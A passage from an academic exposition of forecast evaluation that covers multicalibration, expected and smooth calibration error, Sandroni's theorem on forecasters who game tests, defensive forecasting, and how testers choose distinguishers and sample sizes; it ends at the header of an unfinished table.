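Sample access corresponds in the same way to multicalibration, which applies the comparison to smaller cells, each consisting of the members of a group who received the same forecast. For each cell, one distinguisher outputs 1 for the people in it with outcome 1. Conversely, each distinguisher gives one group for every combination of outcome and forecast value. Dwork and colleagues round the forecasts to a fixed list of values to keep the number of cells finite.

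Small cells make this requirement much stricter. Suppose there are ten forecast values, the smallest group is 10% of the population, and the forecasts in each cell should be within 0.1 of the real rate. The definition allows larger errors on the rarest forecast values in a group, but not on a value that 1% of the group received. Such a cell may contain only 0.1% of the population, so an error of 0.1 there gives an advantage of 0.0001. With ε = 0.0001, the general limit of 1/(3ε²) is over 33 million corrections.

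A looser definition could avoid this problem by multiplying the error in each cell by the cell's size. Dwork and colleagues reject it because a predictor could then pass just by scattering people at random over so many forecast values that every cell was too small to matter.

### Why multicalibration began as a fairness requirement

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. They imagine a lender who gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Suppose the community has 1,000 members, of whom 200 would repay with probability 0.9 and 800 with probability 0.2. Forecasting the average, 0.34, for everyone is calibrated within the community, but it leads the lender to turn down the 200 members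 who would probably repay.

If a simple rule, such as a combination of income and payment history, identifies the 200, the collection can include them as a group, and the lender then has to give them forecasts near 0.9. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would include every group that a computation of a given complexity can pick out from the records, whether or not the group is related to race, sex or another protected attribute.

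They restrict the collection to such groups because an auditor who looks at the outcomes first can always find people whom the forecasts underrated, such as everyone who received a 34% forecast and repaid. Blaming a lender for this would be unreasonable, since nothing in the records set these people apart beforehand. The restriction works like Cournot's requirement that a critic name the improbable event in advance.

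Some fairness criteria compare people by their eventual outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and on two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The mayor is right under a criterion called balance, which requires the average forecast for sunny days to be the same in both cities. But if the true chances were 80% and 20%, forecasts equal to p* would violate balance. A forecaster cannot use Algorithm 1 to satisfy such criteria, because the proof that it stops depends on every correction moving the forecasts towards p*.

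For the same reason, multicalibration does not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a forecaster can correct any existing predictor to make it multicalibrated without increasing its mean squared distance to p*. A hospital that already has a good risk model can therefore start from that model instead of from 1/2.

### Finding the distinguishers

The forecaster has to estimate the advantages from past cases, and surprisingly few are enough for a large class. By a standard inequality, about 61,000 cases suffice to estimate how often each of 1,000 distinguishers outputs 1 on real cases, with 99% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.01 of the true frequencies. Nearly 63 million groups can be defined by the answers to four out of 100 yes-or-no items, but covering all of them raises the number of cases required only to about 116,000.

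Using the same cases for every correction is risky when the distinguishers can see the forecasts. The first correction may partly reflect accidents of the sample, and later estimates from that sample will then be biased. The simplest fix is to use new cases each time, but the number of cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need fewer cases because they borrow techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much an analysis can reveal about any one person in the data and so also keep the forecasts from fitting the sample too closely.

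This problem doesn't arise for distinguishers with no access to the forecasts. In the four-group example, 35% of real cases are old patients who fall ill, whatever the forecaster does. Only the share among simulated cases changes, so one sample of real outcomes can be used for all the corrections.

The search is the more serious obstacle. Checking 63 million distinguishers one by one is feasible, but classes of interest can be far larger, and each correction requires another search. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule in a given class that predicts somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule in the class fits the data well. Computer scientists believe that this is hard for many classes. If a fast method exists for a particular class, the forecaster can use it to find groups where outcomes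 and forecasts differ.

The size limit therefore guarantees that a small predictor exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly. A forecaster who stops because a search found no distinguisher may have missed one that would refute the forecasts.

### Calibration as a form of indistinguishability

Gopalan and Hu use the same idea to study ordinary calibration. The most popular measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average, over the population, of the gap between a person's forecast and how often the event happened among people given that forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove that this error equals the largest advantage of any distinguisher that sees only the forecast and the outcome.

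The predictor that gave 0.8 to a random half of patients and 0.2 to the rest, when every true probability was 0.5, has an expected calibration error of 0.3. The best distinguisher outputs 1 for patients who die after a forecast of 0.8 or survive after a forecast of 0.2. It outputs 1 on half of the real cases and a fifth of the simulated ones, so its advantage is also 0.3.

Expected calibration error allows any distinguisher, so a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu consider a population in which half the people always have outcome 0 and half always have outcome 1. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. But if the forecasts are 0.499 for the first half and 0.501 for the second, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499, because everyone with a forecast of 0.499 has outcome 0 and everyone with a forecast of 0.501 has outcome 1.

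Rounding the forecasts does not reliably solve this. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 11 equal intervals and round each forecast to the middle of its interval, both forecasts become 0.5 and the error is zero. With ten intervals, they become 0.45 and 0.55, and the error is 0.45. If forecasts differ from person to person, the error can also be impossible to measure from a sample of reasonable size. When no two people have the same forecast, the error is the average distance between the forecasts and p*.

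Gopalan and Hu favour restricting the class to distinguishers whose output changes only gradually with the forecast. The resulting measure is called smooth calibration error, and it is about 0.0005 for the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. This is a sensible way to grade predictors because the verdict should not depend on a forecast's third decimal place.

A distinguisher with a sharp cutoff can be more useful for building a predictor, though. If the forecast is 0.501 for everyone whose outcome is 1 and 0.499 for everyone else, the distinguisher that outputs 1 when the forecast is above 0.5 and the outcome is 1 has an advantage of about 0.25. Correcting the forecasts accordingly would move them most of the way to 0 and 1. But a forecaster who started from 0.5 for everyone and had only this class of distinguishers would pass immediately and learn nothing.

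### Outcomes with more than two values

In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork and colleagues extend OI from Bernoulli outcomes, which can only be 0 or 1, to outcomes with more possible values. For example, a patient may go home within a day, go home within a week, stay longer, or die in hospital. In the most demanding version, which they call generative OI, the predictor gives each patient a probability for every possible outcome, and distinguishers may see all these probabilities.

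The forecaster again starts with a guess, such as 25% for each of the four outcomes, and looks for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. For each patient, the forecaster lists the outcomes that make the distinguisher output 1. If the distinguisher outputs 1 too rarely on simulated cases, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of these outcomes by a number slightly greater than 1. If the distinguisher outputs 1 too often, the number is slightly less than 1. The forecaster then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

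Suppose that half the patients are old, and that 70% of the old patients stay longer than a week or die. The starting forecast gives these two outcomes a combined probability of 50%, so a distinguisher that checks whether a patient is old and has either outcome has an advantage of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.08, the multiplier is about 1.04, and the combined forecast for old patients rises from 50% to 51%.

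These steps are small, but their number is limited. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities represents another, and each correction reduces it by at least ε²/4. If all outcomes start equally likely, the divergence starts at no more than the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes. With a tolerance of 0.08, this allows at most about 870 corrections for four outcomes and about 4,300 for a thousand. An outcome with no upper limit requires a better starting guess, because the divergence may otherwise be infinite. The computing time also grows with the number of outcomes, since the forecaster has to rescale the probability of every outcome.

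Forecasters can save effort by describing each patient's outcome with a few numbers, such as the average and spread of a bell curve, but this can make OI impossible to satisfy. Suppose half of all patients stay in hospital for one day and half for nine, and nothing in the files shows which. A bell curve with the right average and spread implies that about 38% of stays last between three and seven days, though none do. Any other bell curve would fail in other ways. Yes-or-no outcomes avoid this problem because a single probability describes them completely.

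Forecasters often want to predict only an average, such as the expected length of a stay, so simulating outcomes requires choosing the rest of the distribution. Under what Dwork and colleagues call existential OI, the forecasts pass if a single choice satisfies all the distinguishers. In essence, one of their examples supposes that real stays never exceed eight days and half last no more than four, but the forecast average is eight. Simulated stays of exactly eight days would satisfy a distinguisher that checks the eight-day limit. Stays of zero or 16 days, decided by a coin toss, would satisfy one that checks how many last no more than four. No set of stays with an average of eight can satisfy both, because stays that meet both conditions average at most six days.

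The link with multicalibration also weakens. A forecaster can check forecast averages against a group because the group's average is the average of its members' averages. This is not true of variance, the usual measure of spread. If one patient is certain to stay for one day and another for nine, each has a variance of zero, but the pair has a variance of 16. Dwork and colleagues show that the comparison works within groups of patients who have the same forecast average, a method that Jung and colleagues had used in 2021.

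Distinguishers need some access to the forecast averages to test the forecast variances reliably. If they can see the variances but not the averages, a predictor that gives every patient a variance of zero can pass even when lengths of stay are highly unpredictable. Its simulated patients can each have a length of stay that is fixed in advance, with no detectable pattern, as in the predetermined world. A distinguisher that also saw the averages could refute this predictor by checking whether each patient stayed for exactly the forecast number of days.

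## Does passing the tests show that a forecaster knows anything?

A programmer who knows no medicine could run Algorithm 1 on a clinic's records and obtain forecasts that satisfy outcome indistinguishability, though the programmer would at least have learned something from the records. In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who starts with no data and no theory can still be almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

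Pomatto (2021) contrasts a true expert, who knows the probabilities that govern the outcomes and reports them honestly, with a strategic forecaster, who knows nothing about the outcomes but wants to pass the test and gain a false reputation for competence. If both are sure to pass, passing is no evidence that a forecaster is an expert, so the test doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe.

### Calibration without knowledge

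In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters in a place where dry and wet days strictly alternate, like the one Dawid imagined.

| Forecast for dry days | Forecast for wet days | Calibrated? | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | No | 0.01 |

The third forecaster has noticed the pattern but is not calibrated, because it never rains on the days given 10% and always rains on the days given 90%.

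Checking only the even-numbered days exposes the constant 50% forecast here. But suppose the weather instead alternates between two dry days and two wet days. Half of the even-numbered days are then wet, and so are half of the odd-numbered ones, so the constant 50% passes both checks. The tester needs a different rule, such as checking every day that follows two dry days, since those are always wet. However many rules the tester has, the constant 50% may still pass them all under some fairly simple weather pattern.

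### Why the forecaster has to randomise

An opponent who controlled the weather and saw each forecast first could prevent a forecaster from being calibrated, though. The opponent would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would then differ by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. If the forecaster followed a fixed method, an opponent who knew the method could work out the forecasts without seeing them.

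The forecaster can get around this by randomising. If a coin decides whether tonight's forecast will be 40% or 50%, the opponent has to choose tomorrow's weather without knowing which forecast the coin will select. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can always randomise in a way that is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run against any opponent, even one who knows the method and has seen all the earlier forecasts and outcomes.

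Their 2011 survey proves a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game. The opponent chooses the weather for a fixed number of days, and the forecaster tries to keep the calibration error small. Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal their method in advance, including the odds of any coins they will toss. Each evening the forecaster can then work out the chance of rain from that method and the weather so far, round it to the nearest 10%, and announce it. If the game is long enough, it will rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, give or take the rounding.

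By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, the forecaster doesn't need to be told the opponent's odds. Suppose a child hides a coin in one hand and you guess which. If you knew how often the child chose each hand, you could win at least half the games on average by guessing the more likely one. The theorem implies that some way of guessing wins half the games on average against every child, even if you know nothing about the child's habits. In this game, you can do this by tossing another coin. Similarly, since the forecaster can be calibrated when told the opponent's odds, some random method of forecasting is calibrated against every opponent.

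Adding more checking rules does not stop a forecaster who knows nothing from passing. Foster and Vohra report a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra, which covers any list of rules that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even an endless one. Whatever the weather, a randomised forecaster can be calibrated on the days that each rule on the list picks out. The list can include every rule that a computer program could follow, as Dawid had proposed. Foster and Hart remark in *Calibeating* that guaranteed calibration casts doubt on using calibration to test expertise at all.

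Foster and Vohra distinguish two abilities that a tester might want in a forecaster. A calibrated forecaster can be sure that, at some distant date, their past forecasts will agree with the outcomes. A forecaster who knows the process can also give the right probabilities for what comes after that date. Only a test with uncountably many rules would require the second ability.

### Sandroni's theorem

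Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very large class of tests has the same weakness as calibration. Suppose a tester must decide after a fixed number of days, using a test that passes correct forecasts with a probability of at least 95%, whatever process produces the outcomes. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can use a randomised method that also passes with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

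If a test lasts one day and may fail correct forecasts at most 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can always pass by saying 50%. If the forecast is 30% and it rains, the tester cannot fail the forecaster, because correct forecasts of 30% would then fail 30% of the time. The same is true of any forecast between 5% and 95%, whether or not it rains.

With ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. A forecaster who says 50% every day gives them all the same probability, so the tester may fail this forecaster on up to 51 of them (5%), perhaps including the two that strictly alternate. Always saying 50% is therefore risky, but the forecaster can instead choose at random from many theories of the weather, each of which the tester may fail on a different small set of sequences. The forecaster needs to randomize so that, for every sequence, the chance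 of failing is at most 5%.

Sandroni used the minimax theorem to prove that such a mixture exists. If the opponent had to reveal the probabilities of the 1,024 sequences, the forecaster could adopt them and pass at least 95% of the time, as correct forecasts do. The same holds if the opponent tosses a coin to choose between two sets of probabilities, because the forecaster could adopt their average. The theorem then implies that a single random choice of theories also passes at least 95% of the time against every opponent who doesn't reveal the probabilities.

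Keeping the test secret does not help much. If the tester picks a test at random from a list, the random choice and the chosen test together form a single test that correct forecasts usually pass, and the forecaster can prepare for that combined test.

The theorem limits how much anyone can learn from a pass. Suppose you initially think a forecaster is equally likely to be an expert or a well-prepared impostor. The expert passes at most 100% of the time and the impostor at least 95%, so after a pass the probability that the forecaster is an expert is at most 1/1.95, or about 51%.

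Most bad forecasters, however, are not impostors who have prepared for the test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote, studied 10-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to favourable scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to disasters that happened 12% of the time. A calibration test would have caught both groups. It is useful for catching people who sincerely believe their bad forecasts, but it fails against someone who designs forecasts to pass it. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls research on this problem "strategic hypothesis testing".

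Foster and Vohra write that if one replaces the word "forecast" with "theory", Sandroni's result counts against the idea that anyone can verify a theory on purely empirical grounds. Popper never thought that passing a test verified a theory. But he did expect bad theories to run a risk of refutation, and Sandroni's forecaster runs no more risk than a forecaster who knows the truth.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

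Like any theorem, Sandroni's has assumptions, and economists have found tests that avoid its conclusion by dropping one of them.

**Comparing two forecasters.** It is hard to judge a single forecaster by score alone, because the best possible score depends on how predictable the weather is. Comparing two forecasters on the same days avoids this problem, since both face the same weather. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test for two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra note that the test can be seen as comparing the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what actually happened. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who knows this gives the first ten days' weather a probability of 1, while one who always says 50% gives it 1/1,024.

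A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is unlikely to lose such a comparison badly. The other forecaster plays the role of Ville's sceptic, who bets against the true probabilities, so the chance that the other forecaster's probability for the outcomes is ever 20 times the knowledgeable forecaster's is at most 1 in 20. An ignorant forecaster can't prepare as before, because the test now depends partly on what the rival will announce.

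Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a similar test the same year, called cross-calibration. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts the group gives. If it rains on every day when one forecaster says 50% and another says 100%, the first fails and the second passes. More generally, two forecasters cannot both be right on average over days when one is always at least ten points higher than the other. If both pass, such days must be rare, so an ignorant forecaster can pass alongside an expert only by agreeing with the expert most of the time.

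Both tests assume that one of the forecasters is an expert. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if none is, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass, however the data turn out. So a comparison may identify the expert in a group that contains one, but it cannot show that the group contains one.

The forecasters must also not see each other's forecasts in advance. Otherwise an impostor could copy a single rival or, with many rivals, roughly follow whoever has done best so far. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method for someone who sees 100 experts' forecasts each day before announcing their own. However long this continues, the copier's total Brier penalty is never more than about 2.3 above the best expert's.

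A tester can require the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, giving a forecast for each day after every possible history. For ten days of yes-or-no events, this means 1,023 forecasts, of which only ten will be used. Eddie Dekel and Feinberg proposed a test of this kind in 2006. It assigns each theory a signature, a set of infinite sequences that has probability 1 under that theory but probability 0 under nearly all others, in a technical sense of "nearly all". The forecaster fails if the actual sequence is not in their theory's signature.

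Olszewski and Sandroni found that a forecaster who randomises suitably can still pass the original version of the test. Dekel and Feinberg gave a modified version that no ignorant forecaster can pass, but it assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute from their standard axioms. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that does not need this assumption.

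A more practical drawback is that these tests cannot be finished in finite time. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore also devised a test that fails a forecaster after finitely many days but passes one only after infinitely many. Every ignorant forecaster is likely to fail eventually, but this can take an extremely long time that varies by forecaster.

To keep out ignorant forecasters, the tester needs both the complete theory and unlimited time. With a deadline, the minimax argument still shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass, even one who has to submit a complete theory. Without the complete theory, unlimited time doesn't help. In 2008 the game theorist Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test based only on the forecasts actually made, provided that correct forecasts always pass it and that it belongs to the very broad mathematical class of Borel tests. A tester who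 follows Dawid's prequential principle ignores what a forecaster would have said had the weather been different, and so cannot keep ignorant forecasters out.

Sandroni's proof puts no limit on the forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) devised a test that takes time proportional to the length of the record. An ignorant forecaster can pass it only by solving problems that are believed to be beyond any computer.

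The tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by its factors. Suppose that, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the first 14 days give 8,633 in binary and the next 14 give 89 and 97. The tester can easily check these factors by multiplying them. The forecaster passes only if their forecasts gave the weather on those last 14 days a combined probability of at least 5%. Correct forecasts rarely fail, because if the factors really had less than a 5% chance of appearing, they would appear less than 5% of the time. Someone who forecasts 50% every day gives the factors a probability of 1 in 16,384 and fails.

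An ignorant forecaster who can factor 8,633 could still pass. But nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers with hundreds of digits, and much commercial cryptography depends on this. Real weather does not encode the factors of a number, so the test would catch ignorant forecasters only in a contrived world. The example still shows that a simple test can be hard to fool. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be sceptical of forecasts if passing a simple test required a vastly more complicated forecaster.

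Sandroni's theorem concerns tests that pass correct forecasts whatever the process. A tester who knows that only some processes are possible can use a test that uninformed forecasters can't reliably pass. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein consider processes that a forecaster can learn from data and that eventually leave little more to learn. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which they will be able to predict future frequencies precisely. An expert can name one, but someone who doesn't know the process can't tell how long the learning will take.

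Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, allow any process but accept that some experts will fail. No ignorant forecaster can pass their version of the calibration test. Experts fail it only on a topologically small set of processes, but the tester may face a process in that set.

### Defensive forecasting

Other researchers welcome the possibility of passing every test in a class. In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses each forecast to correct past errors instead of trying to foresee the next outcome. Perdomo and Recht illustrate the method with a simple test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days.

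The forecaster keeps a running total of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts. If it is positive, the forecasts have been too low and the next forecast is 100%. Otherwise the next forecast is 0%. So the forecaster says 0% on the first day and after that predicts the previous day's weather. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than one. But in the place where wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

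A forecaster who starts out just as ignorant can pass a better test only by picking up the pattern, even though this looks like a perfect example of what worried Sandroni. Suppose the tester checks odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately, and the forecaster keeps a separate total for each. If the first day is dry, the forecaster makes a single mistake, on day 2. After that, the forecast is 0% for every odd-numbered day, all of which are dry, and 100% for every even-numbered day, all of which are wet.

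The general method handles many tests at once. Suppose E is the running total for one test, and the forecaster says p on a day with outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for none. Then E² changes by

> 2E(y − p) + (y − p)²

If E is positive, a forecast of 100% makes y − p zero or negative, and if E is negative, a forecast of 0% makes y − p zero or positive, so the first term is never positive. The second is at most 1, so after T days E² is at most T and E is at most √T in size. The average error per day is therefore at most 1/√T, or 0.01 after 10,000 days.

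When there are several tests, bringing one total closer to zero may require a higher forecast, and another a lower one. So for each possible forecast for today, the forecaster adds up all the past errors, giving more weight to days that the tests would treat like today. If the sum is positive or zero even for a forecast of 100%, the forecaster says 100%. If it is negative or zero for a forecast of 0%, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise the sum changes from positive to negative somewhere in between, and the forecaster chooses the forecast that makes it zero. The first term is then zero, whatever the weather does.

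This method needs no coin tosses, even against the opponent who controls the weather, because it covers only tests whose results change gradually with the forecast, such as smooth calibration. That opponent relied on 49.9% and 50.1% being treated as completely different forecasts. Against this opponent, the forecasts would settle close to 50%, some just below it and followed by rain, others just above it and followed by dry days. They would pass a test that treats them almost alike, because about half of these days would be wet.

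A forecaster who also wants ordinary calibration can round at random. For example, a forecast of 47% becomes 50% with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.3, which keeps the average at 47%. The opponent may know the 47% but cannot know which of the two numbers the forecaster will announce. This method explicitly constructs the kind of forecaster that the minimax proof only shows to exist.

Perdomo and Recht warn that such forecasts are only as good as the test. In one of their examples, a forecaster must name an amount of rain each day that the actual rainfall stays below on 90% of days. The forecaster can achieve exactly 90% without any weather data by naming an impossibly large amount on nine days out of ten and a negative amount on the tenth. Better tests rule this out, but nobody can be sure in advance that the patterns a test looks for will be present in future data.

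### Outcome indistinguishability without a population

The definition by Dwork and colleagues assumes a population from which one can draw individuals at random, and their proofs refer to Nature's probability p*. Believers in personal probability may reject both, and so may Höltgen. An online version of the definition needs neither. In that version, the forecaster deals with cases one at a time and learns each outcome before the next forecast.

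Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, define it as follows. In each round t, the forecaster sees a record x_t and announces probabilities for the possible outcomes, together with a summary p_t of them for the distinguishers to use. The real outcome y_t then becomes known. Anyone can also draw a simulated outcome ỹ_t from the announced probabilities. After T rounds, the gap for a distinguisher f is

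> | [f(x₁, p₁, y₁) + … + f(x_T, p_T, y_T)] − [f(x₁, p₁, ỹ₁) + … + f(x_T, p_T, ỹ_T)] |

where each term is an average over the forecaster's own coin tosses and the simulated draws. The forecaster satisfies online OI if, for every distinguisher in the class and whatever the outcomes, the gap grows more slowly than T. The average gap per round then shrinks to zero.

Their method, also called Defensive Generation, keeps the gap below a constant times √T, so the average gap is at most that constant divided by √T. The constant depends on the distinguishers, and if it is 1, the average gap is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Farina and Perdomo point out that even if the outcomes were drawn at random from the announced probabilities, chance would produce a gap of about √T. A forecaster who initially knows nothing therefore does about as well on these tests, apart from the constant,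 as one whose probabilities were right from the start.

The records and outcomes can come from anywhere, including an opponent who is trying to make the forecasts fail. Farina and Perdomo put "truth" in quotation marks because "there is no underlying distribution to speak of". The only probabilities in the definition are those the forecaster announces. The definition therefore avoids the objection of critics who deny that individual events have true probabilities, and it also follows the prequential principle.

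The method also works for outcomes other than yes or no, and for infinitely many distinguishers at once. Earlier methods either dealt only with yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the distinguishers one by one. Farina and Perdomo give the example of forecasting the amount of rain in all 50 US states each day. Their forecaster gets the average for each state right, and how the amounts in any two states vary together. For example, rain in Rhode Island is more likely when there is a storm in Massachusetts.

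These forecasts satisfy distinguishers that check averages and pairs of states, but they need not resemble weather in other ways. In the method for such cases, the forecaster draws each day's simulated rainfall from a list of at most 101 patterns, and a pattern can include negative rainfall in some states. A distinguisher that checked for negative rainfall would easily refute such a forecaster.

The online method can also produce a predictor for a fixed population, as Algorithm 1 does. Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who goes through a clinic's past records one at a time, as if each patient had just arrived, and saves the forecasting rule used at each step. For a new patient, the forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random. If the records are a random sample from the new patient's population, the forecasts for new patients have almost the same guarantee as those for past patients.

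### The forecasts or the forecaster?

Farina and Perdomo show that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy online outcome indistinguishability. Although Dwork and colleagues carefully separate distinguishers from the tests to which Sandroni's theorem applies, passing distinguishers is therefore no better evidence of knowledge than passing those tests.

Whether this matters depends on what one wants to evaluate. Economists who study expert testing mostly want to learn about the forecaster. An investor choosing a fund manager, for instance, wants a record that an ignorant manager could not have produced. If a valid forecast must provide this kind of evidence, Sandroni's theorem is a serious problem, and testers need rival experts, complete theories or some knowledge of the process.

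Defensive forecasters judge validity by how forecasts relate to outcomes, regardless of how the forecasts were made. They therefore see the ease of producing valid forecasts as an advantage, just as a cheap way to make accurate clocks would be. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, takes the success of defensive forecasting to show that we don't need a valid objective model. He thinks the crucial question is whether people agree on a repetitive structure, meaning a series of events on which to judge the forecasts. Dwork and colleagues' criterion fits the defensive forecasters' view because it concerns the predictor, not whoever built it.

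Shafer called trust in a good record a form of induction. Trusting a defensive forecaster to keep passing a fixed class of tests requires no induction, because it is mathematically guaranteed to pass them even if the climate changes completely. Its good record is therefore no reason to think that it has understood the climate.

Olszewski and Peski observe in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* that the literature on testing experts does not specify how anyone benefits from learning whether a forecaster is an expert. Expertise may make no difference if the forecasts are equally good. But a defensive forecaster needs feedback, and the guarantees take time to become useful. At one outcome a day, 10,000 rounds take 27 years. Someone who uses this method to forecast five-year survival with a new drug gets little feedback until patients start dying or five years have passed, whereas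 an oncologist who understands the drug may be right about the first patient who takes it.

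## Which tests count, and what testers may inspect

A defensive forecaster is certain to pass any class of tests known in advance, so how much a pass shows depends on the class. Applying outcome indistinguishability requires choosing the distinguishers, the tolerance and the records, and deciding whether testers may query the program or see only its forecasts for the cases being tested. Dwork and colleagues' definition leaves these choices open, and the same program can pass under one set of choices and fail under another.

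### From all possible tests to none

The strictest class has one distinguisher for every possible set of individuals. Each outputs 1 exactly when the individual is in its set and has outcome 1. Only forecasts that are close to p* on average pass. The class includes a distinguisher for the people whose forecasts are too low and another for those whose forecasts are too high. The advantages of these two add up to the average distance between p̃ and p*, so if neither exceeds the tolerance, that distance is at most twice the tolerance, or 0.1 with a tolerance of 0.05.

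No tester can apply this standard, because finding the two sets requires knowing p*. Guessing the sets from the outcomes doesn't work either. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has a 0.5 chance of surviving five years, and the predictor correctly forecasts 0.5 for all of them. Five years later, a tester lists the 500 or so survivors and uses that list as the set. On these 1,000 patients, the distinguisher outputs 1 on about 50% of real cases and 25% of simulated ones, so the correct forecasts appear to fail with an advantage of 0.25. The list doesn't help test forecasts for new patients, because none of them is on it.

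At the other extreme, if every distinguisher in the class ignores the outcome, every predictor passes, including one that forecasts 0 for everyone. A class whose only distinguisher outputs the outcome itself tests only whether the average forecast is right. In the four groups of patients with true rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, forecasts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would therefore pass.

The developer of a risk score benefits from a weak class of distinguishers, so someone else should choose the class, such as a regulator or the hospital that buys the score. The regulator can publish most of the class. A developer who then uses Algorithm 1 to satisfy the published distinguishers has made the forecasts right on those points, as the regulator wanted. But it makes sense to hold a few distinguishers back, because the regulator can learn what the published list was missing from forecasts that pass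 it and fail the others.

### How many cases a list of tests needs

The figure of 61,000 cases for a forecaster with 1,000 distinguishers came from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations. Testers can use it too, provided that they choose their distinguishers before they see any outcomes. To estimate how often each of M distinguishers outputs 1 on real cases, with every estimate within t of the true rate and a probability of at most α that any estimate is further off, it is enough to have

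> ln(2M/α) / (2t²)

cases. The table uses 95% confidence, so α is 0.05.

| Distinguishers | Cases for a margin of 0.05 | Cases for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | about 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | about 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3,500 | about 87,500 |

The number of distinguishers matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. The margin matters much more and must be smaller than the tolerance. If both are 0.05, a distinguisher with a true advantage of 0.09 may appear to have an advantage of only 0.04, and a bad predictor may pass. The rates on simulated cases are easier to estimate because they require files and forecasts but no real outcomes, which may take years to arrive.

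A random sample of 2,120 patients contains only about 21 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. The survival rate among 21 people can easily differ from the true rate by 0.2 by chance, so an error of that size in the group's forecasts could go undetected. A tester who cares about the group should collect cases from it directly, and 738 members are enough to estimate its survival rate to within 0.05. Otherwise, whoever sets the tolerance and sample size also decides, perhaps without noticing, which groups are too small to protect.

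### Training a program to find the test

A list of tests drawn up in advance can miss the pattern that matters. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) train a classifier to look for it. They use every case twice, once with its real outcome and once with an outcome simulated from the forecast. On part of the data, an ordinary classifier learns to guess which version is which, and it then serves as the distinguisher on the remaining cases. The tester therefore cannot repeat the mistake of the list of survivors, which was built from the same outcomes it was tried on.

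Chen and Lei pair real cases with simulated ones and count how often the distinguisher rates the simulated case as more likely to be simulated. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect distinguisher gives 1. The separation between the real and simulated cases is the amount by which the best possible distinguisher would exceed 0.5. Users choose how much separation they will tolerate, and the test rejects the forecasts if the trained distinguisher's score exceeds 0.5 by more than that amount, after allowing for chance. A more efficient version splits the data into five parts, trains on four and checks on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for checking.

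When the simulated forecasts were correct, the two versions of the test wrongly rejected them in 3.6% to 5.4% of 500 runs, depending on the sample size, close to the intended 5%. When the forecasts were wrong, both versions detected the error more reliably than an earlier test, GRASP, and the five-part version did better than the other. A poorly trained distinguisher misses errors but doesn't cause false alarms. In one simulation where only five of the 200 recorded measurements affected the outcome, a method that looks for a few relevant measurements made a much better distinguisher than two general-purpose methods.

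Chen and Lei also compared three kinds of classifier on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained each classifier on 10,000 images and used 60,000 others for the evaluation. The table gives a 95% confidence lower limit on the separation.

| Classifier | Accuracy, digits | Separation, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Separation, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
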